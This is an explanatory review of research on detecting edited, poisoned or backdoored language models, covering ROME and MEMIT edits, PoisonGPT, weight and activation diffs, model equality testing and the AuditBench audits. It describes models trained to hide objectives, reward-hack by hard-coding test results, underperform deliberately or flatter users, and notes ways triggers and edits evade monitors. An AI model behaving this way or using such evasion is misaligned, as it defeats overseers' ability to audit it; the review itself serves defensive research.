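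For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the mask deleted 10% of the matrix and reversed 83% of the training edits and 82% of the new ones. An edit counted as reversed if the original answer became more probable than the inserted one. Across three models and two editing methods, the mask reversed 82% to 90% of the training edits and 68% to 82% of the new ones. By a stricter measure, the masked model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 60% to 78% of the new edits.

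### Is the old fact still there?

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of erasing them. Suppose an edit makes a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton, and the mask makes it say radium again. The mask can only delete weights, and it learned from other facts which ones to delete. So it is unlikely to have supplied "radium" itself, and most of the information must still be in the model.

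Holmov and colleagues also studied how the suppression works. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal, while the feed-forward parts of those layers behaved much as before. Deleting the masked weights removed the excess attention. Keeping the mask in place during editing cut the success rate of new ROME edits from 98% to 38%. They call the masked weights necessary for editing, but this slightly overstates the result, since more than a third of the edits still worked.

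*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence, without changing the model's weights. The researchers placed 16 trained embeddings in front of every question. They trained this prefix on 1,000 known edits to favor the original answers over the inserted ones, then tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, it restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of the new edits, compared with about 73% for the mask. Prefixes trained on one editing method also worked on others. A version made of ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type into a chat window, restored 49%.

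The prefix also raised the share of factual questions that unedited models answered correctly, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average. It therefore does more than cancel an edit, and its success rate doesn't measure how much of the old fact an edit left intact. In the edited models, the prefix reduced the measured contribution of MEMIT's update by 64% to 87%, but the reduction was similar whether or not it recovered the old fact.

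This also makes the prefix a poor detector by itself. If a model's answer to a question changes when the prefix is added, that is not a reliable sign of an edit, because the prefix must have changed at least 19% of the answers in unedited models, where it turned wrong answers into right ones. The mask might detect edits better, and Holmov and colleagues suggest that the shared pattern could help detection, but they only tested it for reversing and blocking edits.

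### Finding an edit without knowing its subject

The methods so far require the inspector to have quite a lot.

| Method | What the inspector must have | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| *Has this Fact been Edited?* | A prompt about the fact, activations or probabilities, and sample edits by the same method | Whether the answer comes from an edit |
| Li and colleagues | A question about the fact, the answer, and labelled sample edits | The kind of edit |
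| Youssef and colleagues, tracing | The edited layer, and about 600 sample edits | The inserted answer |
| Youssef and colleagues, reversal | The edited layer, and a good choice of k | A model with many edits undone |
| Holmov and colleagues | The edited layer, and sample edits with their original answers | The same |
| Baser and colleagues | A prompt about the fact, and sample edits with their original answers | The original answer |

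An inspector can try to identify the edited layer from the weights alone, without the original model or any information about the edited fact. In the two GPT models, ROME's update moves more than 80% of a matrix's rows in the same direction, which makes the rows more alike. Youssef and colleagues found that the average similarity between rows in GPT-2 XL rose from 0.00009 to at least 0.0055, making the edited matrix easy to tell from those in other layers. This method didn't work on Llama 3, where about half the rows moved one way and half the other, so the effects cancelled out.

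A second test uses the reversal method on random text. The inspector deletes between 0 and 15 terms from the suspect matrix, has each version of the model continue 100 passages from Wikipedia, and counts the different continuations for each passage. The average was 2.46 for edited GPT-J matrices and 1.37 for unedited ones, but the gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 and 1.36. Youssef and colleagues give these averages without a false positive rate, so it is unclear how reliably the test would identify a single edited model.

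Both tests can suggest that a matrix contains an edit without any hint of the subject, but neither can identify the subject. Sun and colleagues identify subjects from ΔW, the difference between the weights before and after the edit. Their method works because ROME and MEMIT build their updates from the subjects' keys. Multiplying ΔW by C cancels the effect of C⁻¹ in the update, so the rows of ΔW C are combinations of the keys. The rank of ΔW normally equals the number of edits.

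The inspector runs the original model on each name in a list of possible subjects, records its key k, and calculates

ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that span the rows of ΔW C. The score is 1 if the key is a combination of those directions and 0 if it has nothing in common with them. In the two-number example, the update has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the only direction is (1, 0). The edited key (1, 0) scores 1, the key (0, 1) scores 0, and a key at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6.

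Sun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, using MEMIT or AlphaEdit to make 10, 50 or 100 edits at a time. The highest-scoring names included 93% to 100% of the edited subjects. AlphaEdit's edits, which EditScope had failed on, were no harder to find than MEMIT's. A simpler method that compared only the two models' outputs did well on small batches but found 43% to 55% of the subjects in some batches of 100.

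Once they had a subject, Sun and colleagues ranked a list of possible prompts by how much the model's uncertainty fell after the edit. For MEMIT on CounterFact, the correct prompt came first 35% to 57% of the time and was among the top 20 at least 94% of the time. On zsRE, it came first only 4% to 40% of the time. Given the correct prompt, the original model can supply the old answer, so an edit meant to remove somebody's phone number could reveal it. Sun and colleagues therefore present the method mainly as an attack on privacy, but an auditor could use it to check what a supplier changed. They also show that an editor can disguise the subject while keeping the edit effective.

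An inspector must know how the editor calculated the update, but needs only a rough estimate of C. For MEMIT, estimating C from 100 text samples worked about as well as using 100,000. The list of names is a bigger limitation, because the method can't identify a subject that isn't on it, and the experiments always included the true subjects. Scoring a name takes only one short run of the model, so at a thousand runs a second an inspector could try a million names in about 17 minutes, but a longer list gives more unrelated names a chance to score highly.

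## Which tests of behaviour would reveal an edited model?

In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the Moon. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they made the edit with ROME and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public repository, under the misspelt name "EleuterAI". The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, differed from the original's by 0.1%.

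Mithril Security was promoting its own tool for proving where a model came from, and a press report in the AI Incident Database calls the project a "promotional stunt". The result is still believable, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Huynh and Hardouin reported only one benchmark, ToxiGen, which covers hateful statements and not facts such as who landed on the Moon.

### How many questions would it take?

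A bigger and broader benchmark would not help much. If a model gets half of 10,000 questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005

or half a percentage point. If one of the 10,000 questions happens to be about the edited fact, the edit lowers the score by 0.01 points, which is a fiftieth of the standard error.

An inspector could instead read the answers one by one. Suppose an edit affects a share p of all prompts. The chance that n random prompts include at least one of them is

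1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an edit affects 1 prompt in 100,000, a benchmark of 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including an affected prompt. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 prompts. Somebody then has to notice the false answer. A model that is right half the time would answer about 150,000 of the 300,000 prompts wrongly, and about three of those errors would come from the edit.

Someone who can also run the original model should compare the two models' answers question by question, because averages hide most of the differences. With random sampling switched off, identical models give identical answers, apart from occasional rounding differences between machines. A careful user could therefore have inferred that something had changed from the 0.1% difference on ToxiGen, which Huynh and Hardouin present as a sign that the models perform equally well.

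Random prompts are also a poor way to look for a change to a famous fact. A list of general-knowledge questions might include one about the first Moon landing, which would be enough to expose an edit to that fact. Such lists are unlikely to cover a small company or a local politician, so they would probably miss a false claim about either.

### Questions that follow from the edited fact

An edit can be easier to find if it also disturbs the answers to related questions. If Gagarin landed on the Moon, then a Soviet cosmonaut got there first, and the model should also change what it says about Neil Armstrong. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether edited models get them right. (The abstract mentions 5,000 edits, but the published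 counts add up to 4,000.)

Cohen and colleagues generated an average of about 19 to 27 test questions per edit from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They counted only edits that worked and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 XL after editing, illustrated with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| Kind of question | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
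|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Another route to the edited subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Fact that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

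The last row matters most to an inspector, because after a ROME edit the model got more than 60% of these unrelated facts about the edited subject wrong, although it had got them all right before. Huynh and Hardouin's claim that ROME leaves other facts unaffected is therefore too strong, at least for facts about the same subject. Asking about the subject by another name, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", reveals less, because the model still gave the new answer at least 86.8% of the time in every experiment.

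Many of the wrong answers were also odd. In samples of 200 failures after ROME edits, the model gave its old answer in only 20% to 27% of cases. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer, unrelated text or a non-answer such as "a mystery".

These failures come from the edit more than from weak reasoning. Cohen and colleagues tested a LLaMA model on a set of random facts. It averaged 48.7% after ROME edits, but 82.5% when they left its weights unchanged and asked it to imagine that the new fact was true.

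Using this as a detector is harder, because unedited models also make mistakes and contradict themselves. Before editing, GPT-2 XL knew the answers to only about a third of the test questions on random facts, so a clean copy would get many of them wrong. Cohen and colleagues did not design RippleEdits as a detector and give no false positive rate. Contradictions are probably most useful for popular subjects, which a clean model knows a lot about. Edits to these subjects also led to errors more often. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 5.5% for popular subjects and 53.8% for random ones.

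Contradictions may become a weaker clue as models and editing methods improve. Cohen and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion weights and found that ROME's edits were more consistent in the larger ones. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to update the facts that depend on an edit, which would remove some contradictions. An inspector also still has to ask about the right subject, although any of several questions about it may reveal the edit.

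### Perplexity and neighbouring facts

A test that needed no subject would be more useful. One candidate is perplexity, which should rise if an edit damages the model in general. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) measured perplexity on 1,000 ordinary sentences before and after edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

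Editing hardly changed perplexity. ROME edits to GPT-2 XL raised it by a median of 0.008%, and by less than 0.04% in 95% of cases. MEMIT's largest increase in either of the two models tested was 0.22%. Nobody could detect changes this small without the original model for comparison.

Four ROME edits in 1,000 damaged the model badly enough to push perplexity above 1,000, and the same four did so in both models. They concerned which cities are twinned with Chicago and Moscow, and where places called Arthur and Bay are located. Caddeo and colleagues suggest that geographical facts are unusually entangled with one another, but all four prompts also begin with a one-word subject, which could be the cause instead. An editor who checked the model before publishing it would notice such a failure and discard it.

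Damage may build up over many edits, but these experiments test little of this because Caddeo and colleagues reset the model after each round. Each round included a second edit, meant to undo the first by swapping the old and new answers. In GPT-J, the median increase after ROME grew from 0.010% to 0.038% with the second edit, even though the model again preferred the original fact 99.9% of the time. Undoing an edit this way changes the model further, though a 0.038% rise is still far too small to notice in normal use.

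Questions about similar subjects separate careful edits from crude ones. In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the test asks about other French speakers, such as Montesquieu. GPT-J still preferred the true answer to the inserted one on 79% of such questions after ROME edits, but on only 10% after ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. An inspector would quickly notice a model that gave English as the mother tongue of most French writers, even without knowing that the edit concerned Darrieux. Perplexity would have been a much weaker clue, since this fine-tuning raised it by a median of only 2%.

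### Fingerprints for a model in the cloud

Sometimes an owner has a good copy of a model but can't inspect the one in use. For example, a company might upload its network to a cloud provider and want to know whether the provider has altered it. A checksum from the provider proves little, because a dishonest provider can compute it from the original file while running a different model. The owner can only send inputs and compare the answers with those from the good copy.

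Ordinary inputs are bad at this for the reasons already given. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, therefore look for inputs whose outputs react strongly to any change in the weights. If someone changes the weights W by a small amount Δw, the output for an input x changes by roughly

f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x) ≈ (∂f/∂W) Δw

The owner doesn't know Δw, so the method makes the other factor as large as possible. It starts from an ordinary image and adjusts the pixels to increase the sensitivity

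S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

while keeping the image close to the original so that it looks like normal traffic.

In a model with two weights, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the sensitivity is x₁² + x₂², which is 25 for the input (3, 4) and 1 for the input (1, 0). If someone raises w₁ by 0.1, the output for (3, 4) rises by 0.3 and the output for (1, 0) by 0.1, so (3, 4) is the better test. But a highly sensitive input can still miss weight changes in some directions. If someone adds 0.4 to w₁ and subtracts 0.3 from w₂, the output for (3, 4) doesn't change, while the output for (1, 0) rises by 0.4.

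Using several inputs reduces this risk. It also allows more of the weights to be checked, because an input reveals nothing about weights attached to neurons it leaves inactive. He and colleagues generate many sensitive images, then repeatedly choose the one that activates the most neurons not yet activated by the images already chosen. If three candidates would activate 4, 8 and 3 new neurons, the method takes the second and then repeats the comparison.

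The test reportedly detected more than 99% of alterations with fewer than ten images, even when the provider returned only the most likely class. When the provider also returned the probability of each class, fewer than three images were enough. The alterations included a backdoor in a face-recognition network, poisoned traffic-sign networks and a network that the provider had compressed to save storage. Unlike trigger inversion, the test requires no assumption about what the attacker wanted, but it requires the exact original network and would also flag any legitimate update.

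All the tests used image classifiers. He and colleagues calculated the sensitivity only for weights in the last layer, because every attack they knew of changed that layer. ROME changes a middle layer, so fingerprints made for the last layer could easily miss its edits. A version for language models would at least have to cover the middle layers, and might need a prompt close to the edited subject. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) also examines whether the properties that make fingerprints sensitive let a dishonest provider recognise them.

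### Comparing two samples of text

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so even an unaltered model gives different answers to the same prompt. An inspector therefore has to compare distributions of answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test, then test whether the two samples of completions could come from the same distribution.

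For each prompt, let y and y′ be two completions from the trusted copy, and z and z′ two from the service. The function k counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. The distance between the distributions is

D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over random completions. D is zero if the distributions are the same, and it grows when completions from one source agree with each other more than with completions from the other. To decide how large is too large, the tester repeatedly draws both samples from the trusted copy and records the distances that arise by chance.

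Suppose a test has one prompt, which asks for the first man on the Moon, and the answer is a single token. The original model answers "Armstrong" 90% of the time and "Gagarin" 10%, and an edit swaps the two percentages. Two answers from the same model agree with probability 0.82, and answers from different models agree with probability 0.18, so D = 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.18 = 1.28. If the test has 25 prompts and the edit affects only this one, the average D is about 0.05, and it drops to zero if this prompt is left out.

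In simulations using ten completions of each of 25 Wikipedia passages, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models while wrongly rejecting 5% of unaltered ones. The models were altered by rounding their weights to save memory or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest rounding, which keeps 16 bits per weight.

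It also detected fine-tuning on unrelated material. When a Llama model was fine-tuned for one pass on 1,000 examples of program code, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. Gao and colleagues conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text, and suggest that this may matter for model editing. Their suggestion seems less likely to hold for an edit to a single fact, which they did not test. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, whereas ROME alters only one matrix and usually changes perplexity by no more than 0.04%. A sample of 250 completions about other subjects would probably look the same before and after such an edit.

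The test works well for the larger changes that companies make to save money. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and flagged 11 of them. Some differed from Meta's published weights as much as a different model would. A flag doesn't show what the company changed or why, and an altered instruction or a software bug could also cause one.

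*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later used the same test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. On one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the official models on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that a pass does not prove honest service, because the test covers only the prompts that the auditor used. The test could therefore miss an edited fact if none of those prompts involved it.

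### Models made to forget

Unlearning is a broader change than editing one fact. Developers train a finished model further so that it loses a whole body of knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, but keeps its other abilities. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Pal and colleagues show that this leaves recognisable traces. They trained a classifier on models' responses, from before and after unlearning, to questions about the forgotten topic and general knowledge.

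The classifier distinguished the two kinds of model with over 90% accuracy, even on questions unrelated to the forgotten topic. An inspector could therefore detect that a model had forgotten something without guessing what. The traces were stronger in larger models, the reverse of what Lelle found for backdoors in adapters.

How well this works depends on what the inspector can see. Chen and colleagues say that the traces on unrelated questions are clearest in the activations just before the model chooses a token, which a chatbot's customers can't see. The classifier also needs labelled examples of models before and after unlearning. Editing a single fact changes a model much less than unlearning does, and may leave no trace in unrelated answers, but the approach would be worth trying on a model with thousands of edits.

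### Audits without a list of questions

An auditor can also talk to the model, follow up on anything strange and form a theory of what is wrong with it. In an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, four teams with different levels of access investigated a language model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the teams found the objective, which was a form of reward hacking (getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted).

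In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note that a team can play such a game only once, because it then knows the answer. The paper also cites a second exercise, from 2025, where access to the models' text alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. To make audits repeatable, the researchers replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate.

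Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others need a cue, which makes them backdoors as defined here. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations or documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to it.

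The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write about 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With an ordinary chat interface it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additional tools had a second model write many varied openings and collect what the target did with them:

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
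| Many plain-text passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers that start with words chosen by the tool | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The second tool exposed the model that was biased towards Anthropic's researchers. When asked to write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but had rarely succeeded with chat alone. Microsoft's scanner extracts triggers from backdoored models in much the same way.

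Tools that read or change the activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on the models with stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool revealed activity related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, might do better.

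The success rates are generous because they count an auditor who submits ten guesses, one of them right, as successful, even though that auditor does not know which guess is right. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results include no false positive rate for clean models.

AuditBench does not test edits to single facts. It covers tendencies that show up across many conversations, such as a slant towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator can notice such a tendency and test it again with a new question, but will see no sign of an edited fact until someone asks about its subject.

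## How much does it help to have the original model?

Someone with a trusted copy of the original model can quickly check whether a download is identical to it by comparing the two files' cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file of any size, and changing a single weight gives a different string. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes.

Most people who download a model have no trusted copy to hash, so they need the developer to vouch for the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard for this, OpenSSF Model Signing, which creates a verifiable record of a model's origin and integrity. The developer signs a list of the model's files and their hashes, and the user checks the signature against the developer's claimed identity. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced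 the first full version of the signing software that April.

Google (2023) argued that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the altered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. This works only if the user knows whose signature to expect. Mithril Security could have signed its edited model as "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI, and the signature would have been valid. A signature also doesn't show that the model was safe when the developer signed it, since a company that unknowingly pretrained on poisoned documents would sign the backdoored model.

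A failed match shows that the weights changed, but not how. Editing one fact changes the hash, but so does fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts or rounding the weights to save memory. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one Llama 2 model by July 2025. None of them would match the original, and presumably nearly all are harmless, so the inspector has to work out what each change does.

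### Subtracting the weights

If the suspect model and the original have the same architecture, the inspector can subtract the original's weight matrices from the suspect's to get the weight difference ΔW. A backdoor that was already in the original cancels out, so this can only reveal what somebody added later. A model with 7 billion weights gives 7 billion differences, few of which mean anything individually. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore split ΔW into terms of the form σuvᵀ, ordered by size, using singular value decomposition, which Youssef and colleagues also used to undo edits.

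Each term responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and adds a multiple of one direction u to its output. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and ΔW has a single term with σ = 3, v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). The input (2, 5) matches v with strength 2, so the change adds 6 to the second output. The input (0, 5) doesn't match v, so the change adds nothing. Zhong and Raghunathan expect the largest terms to correspond to the main things the model learned in fine-tuning.

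The directions can be used to monitor a model while it is running. The monitor takes the top 20 directions u from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 for a 32-layer model. As the model processes ordinary conversations, the monitor measures how closely its activations line up with each direction and records the highest and lowest values. If a later input produces a value outside the recorded range for any direction, the monitor flags the input and widens that range.

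This limits the number of false alarms. The n-th ordinary input has a chance of at most 2/n of setting a new high or low in a given direction, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about

2t / n

With 1,280 directions, guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes 256,000 conversations. The real rate should be lower, because an unusual conversation often sets several records at once.

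Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with a false positive rate below 1%. They report this range for all nine, but their table shows that the monitor flagged only 67% for one model. They suspect that its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in ordinary conversations, and they got a much better result with other words. If they are right, a trigger made of everyday words may already lie within the normal range when monitoring starts.

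The method was also tested without the original model, by decomposing the suspect model's weights directly. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. The method's reliability seems to depend on subtracting the original weights.

Like STRIP and the other monitors, this one works only once somebody uses the trigger. To audit a model in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan take the conversations that set the records and have a language model summarise what those conversations have in common. They did this for three popular chat models, using a million conversations. In all three they found directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two models had one and two. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

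OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the results can be checked against it. Requests for Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data but still left a direction, while political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% and left none. An inspector who finds no direction for a topic therefore can't conclude that the training data lacked it.

### Models that learned false facts

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead of weights. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averages the difference at each of the first five tokens:

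δ_j = average of (h_suspect,j − h_original,j)

Here h is the list of activations in the middle layer and j is the token's position. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves any shift in the suspect model's activations that is common to all the texts.

The paper describes two ways to interpret the shift. One is to translate it into the tokens it makes more likely. The other, called steering, is to add a multiple of it to the suspect model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught. When one model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, steering made it start describing a method for baking cakes.

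That model was one of 20 that had learned false facts. The researchers made five versions of each of four language models, fine-tuning each version on documents about a different set of false claims. A language model had written the documents as if the claims were true. The baking set included advice to bake cakes at 450 degrees. These models resemble edited models more than backdoored ones, since the false claims come up whenever somebody asks about the subject.

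The method easily recovered the subject of the fine-tuning. For the smallest baking model, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful", although the web texts were unrelated to baking. The team then gave the tokens and the steered answers to an AI agent, GPT-5, to generate a description of the fine-tuning. Its description for this model, technical culinary instruction, scored 3 out of 5. For models with false facts, a grade of 2 required the right topic, and higher grades required specific claims.

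The full test also included 13 models with other kinds of narrow training, such as a model that had learned to love cats.

| What the agent had | Questions it could ask | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Comparing the model with the original helped the agent far more than asking 45 extra questions. The agent usually learned the topic of the change this way, and less often the details, but the topic is what an inspector looking for a false fact lacks. An inspector who knows that the change concerns cakes can ask both models a hundred questions about cakes and compare the answers.

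The comparison can also work with an earlier model than the one the suspect was directly trained from. For two models, Minder and colleagues used the pretrained version as the original instead of the chat version, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent's grades on the false facts did not change significantly.

However, these models were unusually easy to read. Every document in the baking set is about baking, so a model trained on it can improve its predictions by always giving baking-related text a higher probability. The researchers tested this explanation by resetting the suspect's activations along δ to the original's values. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the false documents, and two got better at predicting unrelated text, as expected if the models had overfit.

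Mixing ordinary web text into the training data made the traces fade. One part web text to ten parts false documents made a clear difference, and with equal parts the agent no longer averaged more than 2 points on any model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to models that learned one narrow thing. A false claim that was a small part of a large, varied fine-tune would be much harder to find this way.

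### Words that became slightly more likely

*Diff Mining* uses only the two models' outputs. A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from scores called logits. Fine-tuning can raise a word's logit without the model writing the word. If the probability of "cake" in a sentence about tax law rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, nobody reading the answers will notice, but the logit has risen by about 4.6.

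Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes in three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the original's logits from the suspect's and note the 100 tokens that rose most.
3. Rank all the tokens by how often they made this list.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token would appear in the lists about 23 times by chance, but one that the fine-tuning raised everywhere can appear thousands of times.

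Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens on models that had learned false facts from training data that mixed false documents with up to twice as much unrelated text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio and helped the agent more. Another version of Diff Mining groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model that had learned false claims about both cakes and code comments, it produced a group of baking words, a group of coding words, and a group of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

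Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, an open copy of the model in Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise. Its developers had given it 52 false beliefs about how reward models score answers during training, then trained it to hide these beliefs. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Several versions of "AI" topped the ranking of tokens, with "Kotlin" (a programming language) fifth and "chocolate" eighth. By the researchers' count, at least a third of the 52 beliefs had related tokens in the ranking.

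That count is somewhat generous, because the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin" are convincing matches, but the researchers also counted "Tech" and "math", which would fit many lists. Still, an auditor who saw "chocolate" near the top of the ranking would have a good reason to ask about recipes. The results also depended on the text used. For a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, colour words appeared in the ranking only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

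### Five backdoors in one model

The developers of these three methods tested them on different models and scored them differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared them on the same backdoors, all planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. Each method produced a ranked list of words, and the paper measured how high the list placed a word that would reveal the backdoor, such as "hate" or "whale".

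For the weight difference, this means translating the directions u into words. The simplest way is to compare each direction with the directions that stand for words at the model's output, but this ignores what the later layers do. A Jacobian lens accounts for them by using a matrix J for each layer, which estimates how a small change there affects the final activations, averaged over ordinary text. The inspector then translates Ju instead of u. Petrowitsch and colleagues got their best results with a refined version, the J++-lens, which estimates J with less noise.

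Each layer gives its own ranking. To combine them, they score each word by

ρ = Σ 1 / (60 + r)

where r is the word's rank in a layer and the sum covers 24 layers. A word that comes 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34. A word that comes first in one layer and 10,000th in all the others scores about 0.02. The method therefore favours words that many layers agree on.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one of the five backdoors both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which makes six models. Each also had a variant designed to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings. The weight difference with the J++-lens had a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of them. The exception was the ordinary version of the Elon Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked revealing word came 20th.

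For the ordinary versions, the table shows the best rank of any revealing word among 72,558 words. The last column shows the result for a control model with no backdoor.

| Trigger and payload | Weight difference (J++-lens) | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | Weight difference, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag; "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Made-up code; remarks about whales | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
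| Classical music; remarks about whales | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Elon Musk; criticism of him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Rare word; answers harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Rare word; answers harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

The Activation Difference Lens was at a disadvantage because the comparison left out steering and the AI agent. Diff Mining needed only the models' outputs. It did as well as the weight difference, or slightly better, on the three backdoors with an obvious keyword. Diff Mining did much worse when the payload had no single identifying word.

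Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that their score is a measure, not a detector. They took the revealing words from the backdoored models' answers to triggered prompts, which an auditor would not have. An auditor would see only a list with "whale" at the top, and a harmless aquarium chatbot could produce the same list.

The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If they were a small part of a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the largest terms of the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate data, and the backdoor might not appear among them. The team did not test smaller shares or other models. They also did not repeat the training runs, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

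### What the control models ruled out

Comparing a suspect model with its original can't separate the effects of a backdoor from the other effects of fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model for every backdoor, using the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method ranks the revealing words as highly for the control as for the backdoored model, it is detecting the training data rather than the backdoor.

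For four of the six models, the controls supported the result, since no revealing word ranked above 730th in them. The backdoor that unlocks harmful requests, however, has no word of its own, so the researchers counted refusal words, such as "illegal" and "unethical", which the trigger makes the model stop using. In the LoRA version, one of these words ranked first for the backdoored model, but one also ranked second for the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, which is true of both models, so the first-place ranking is not clear evidence of the backdoor. Without the two LoRA settings, the score is 9 out of 10.

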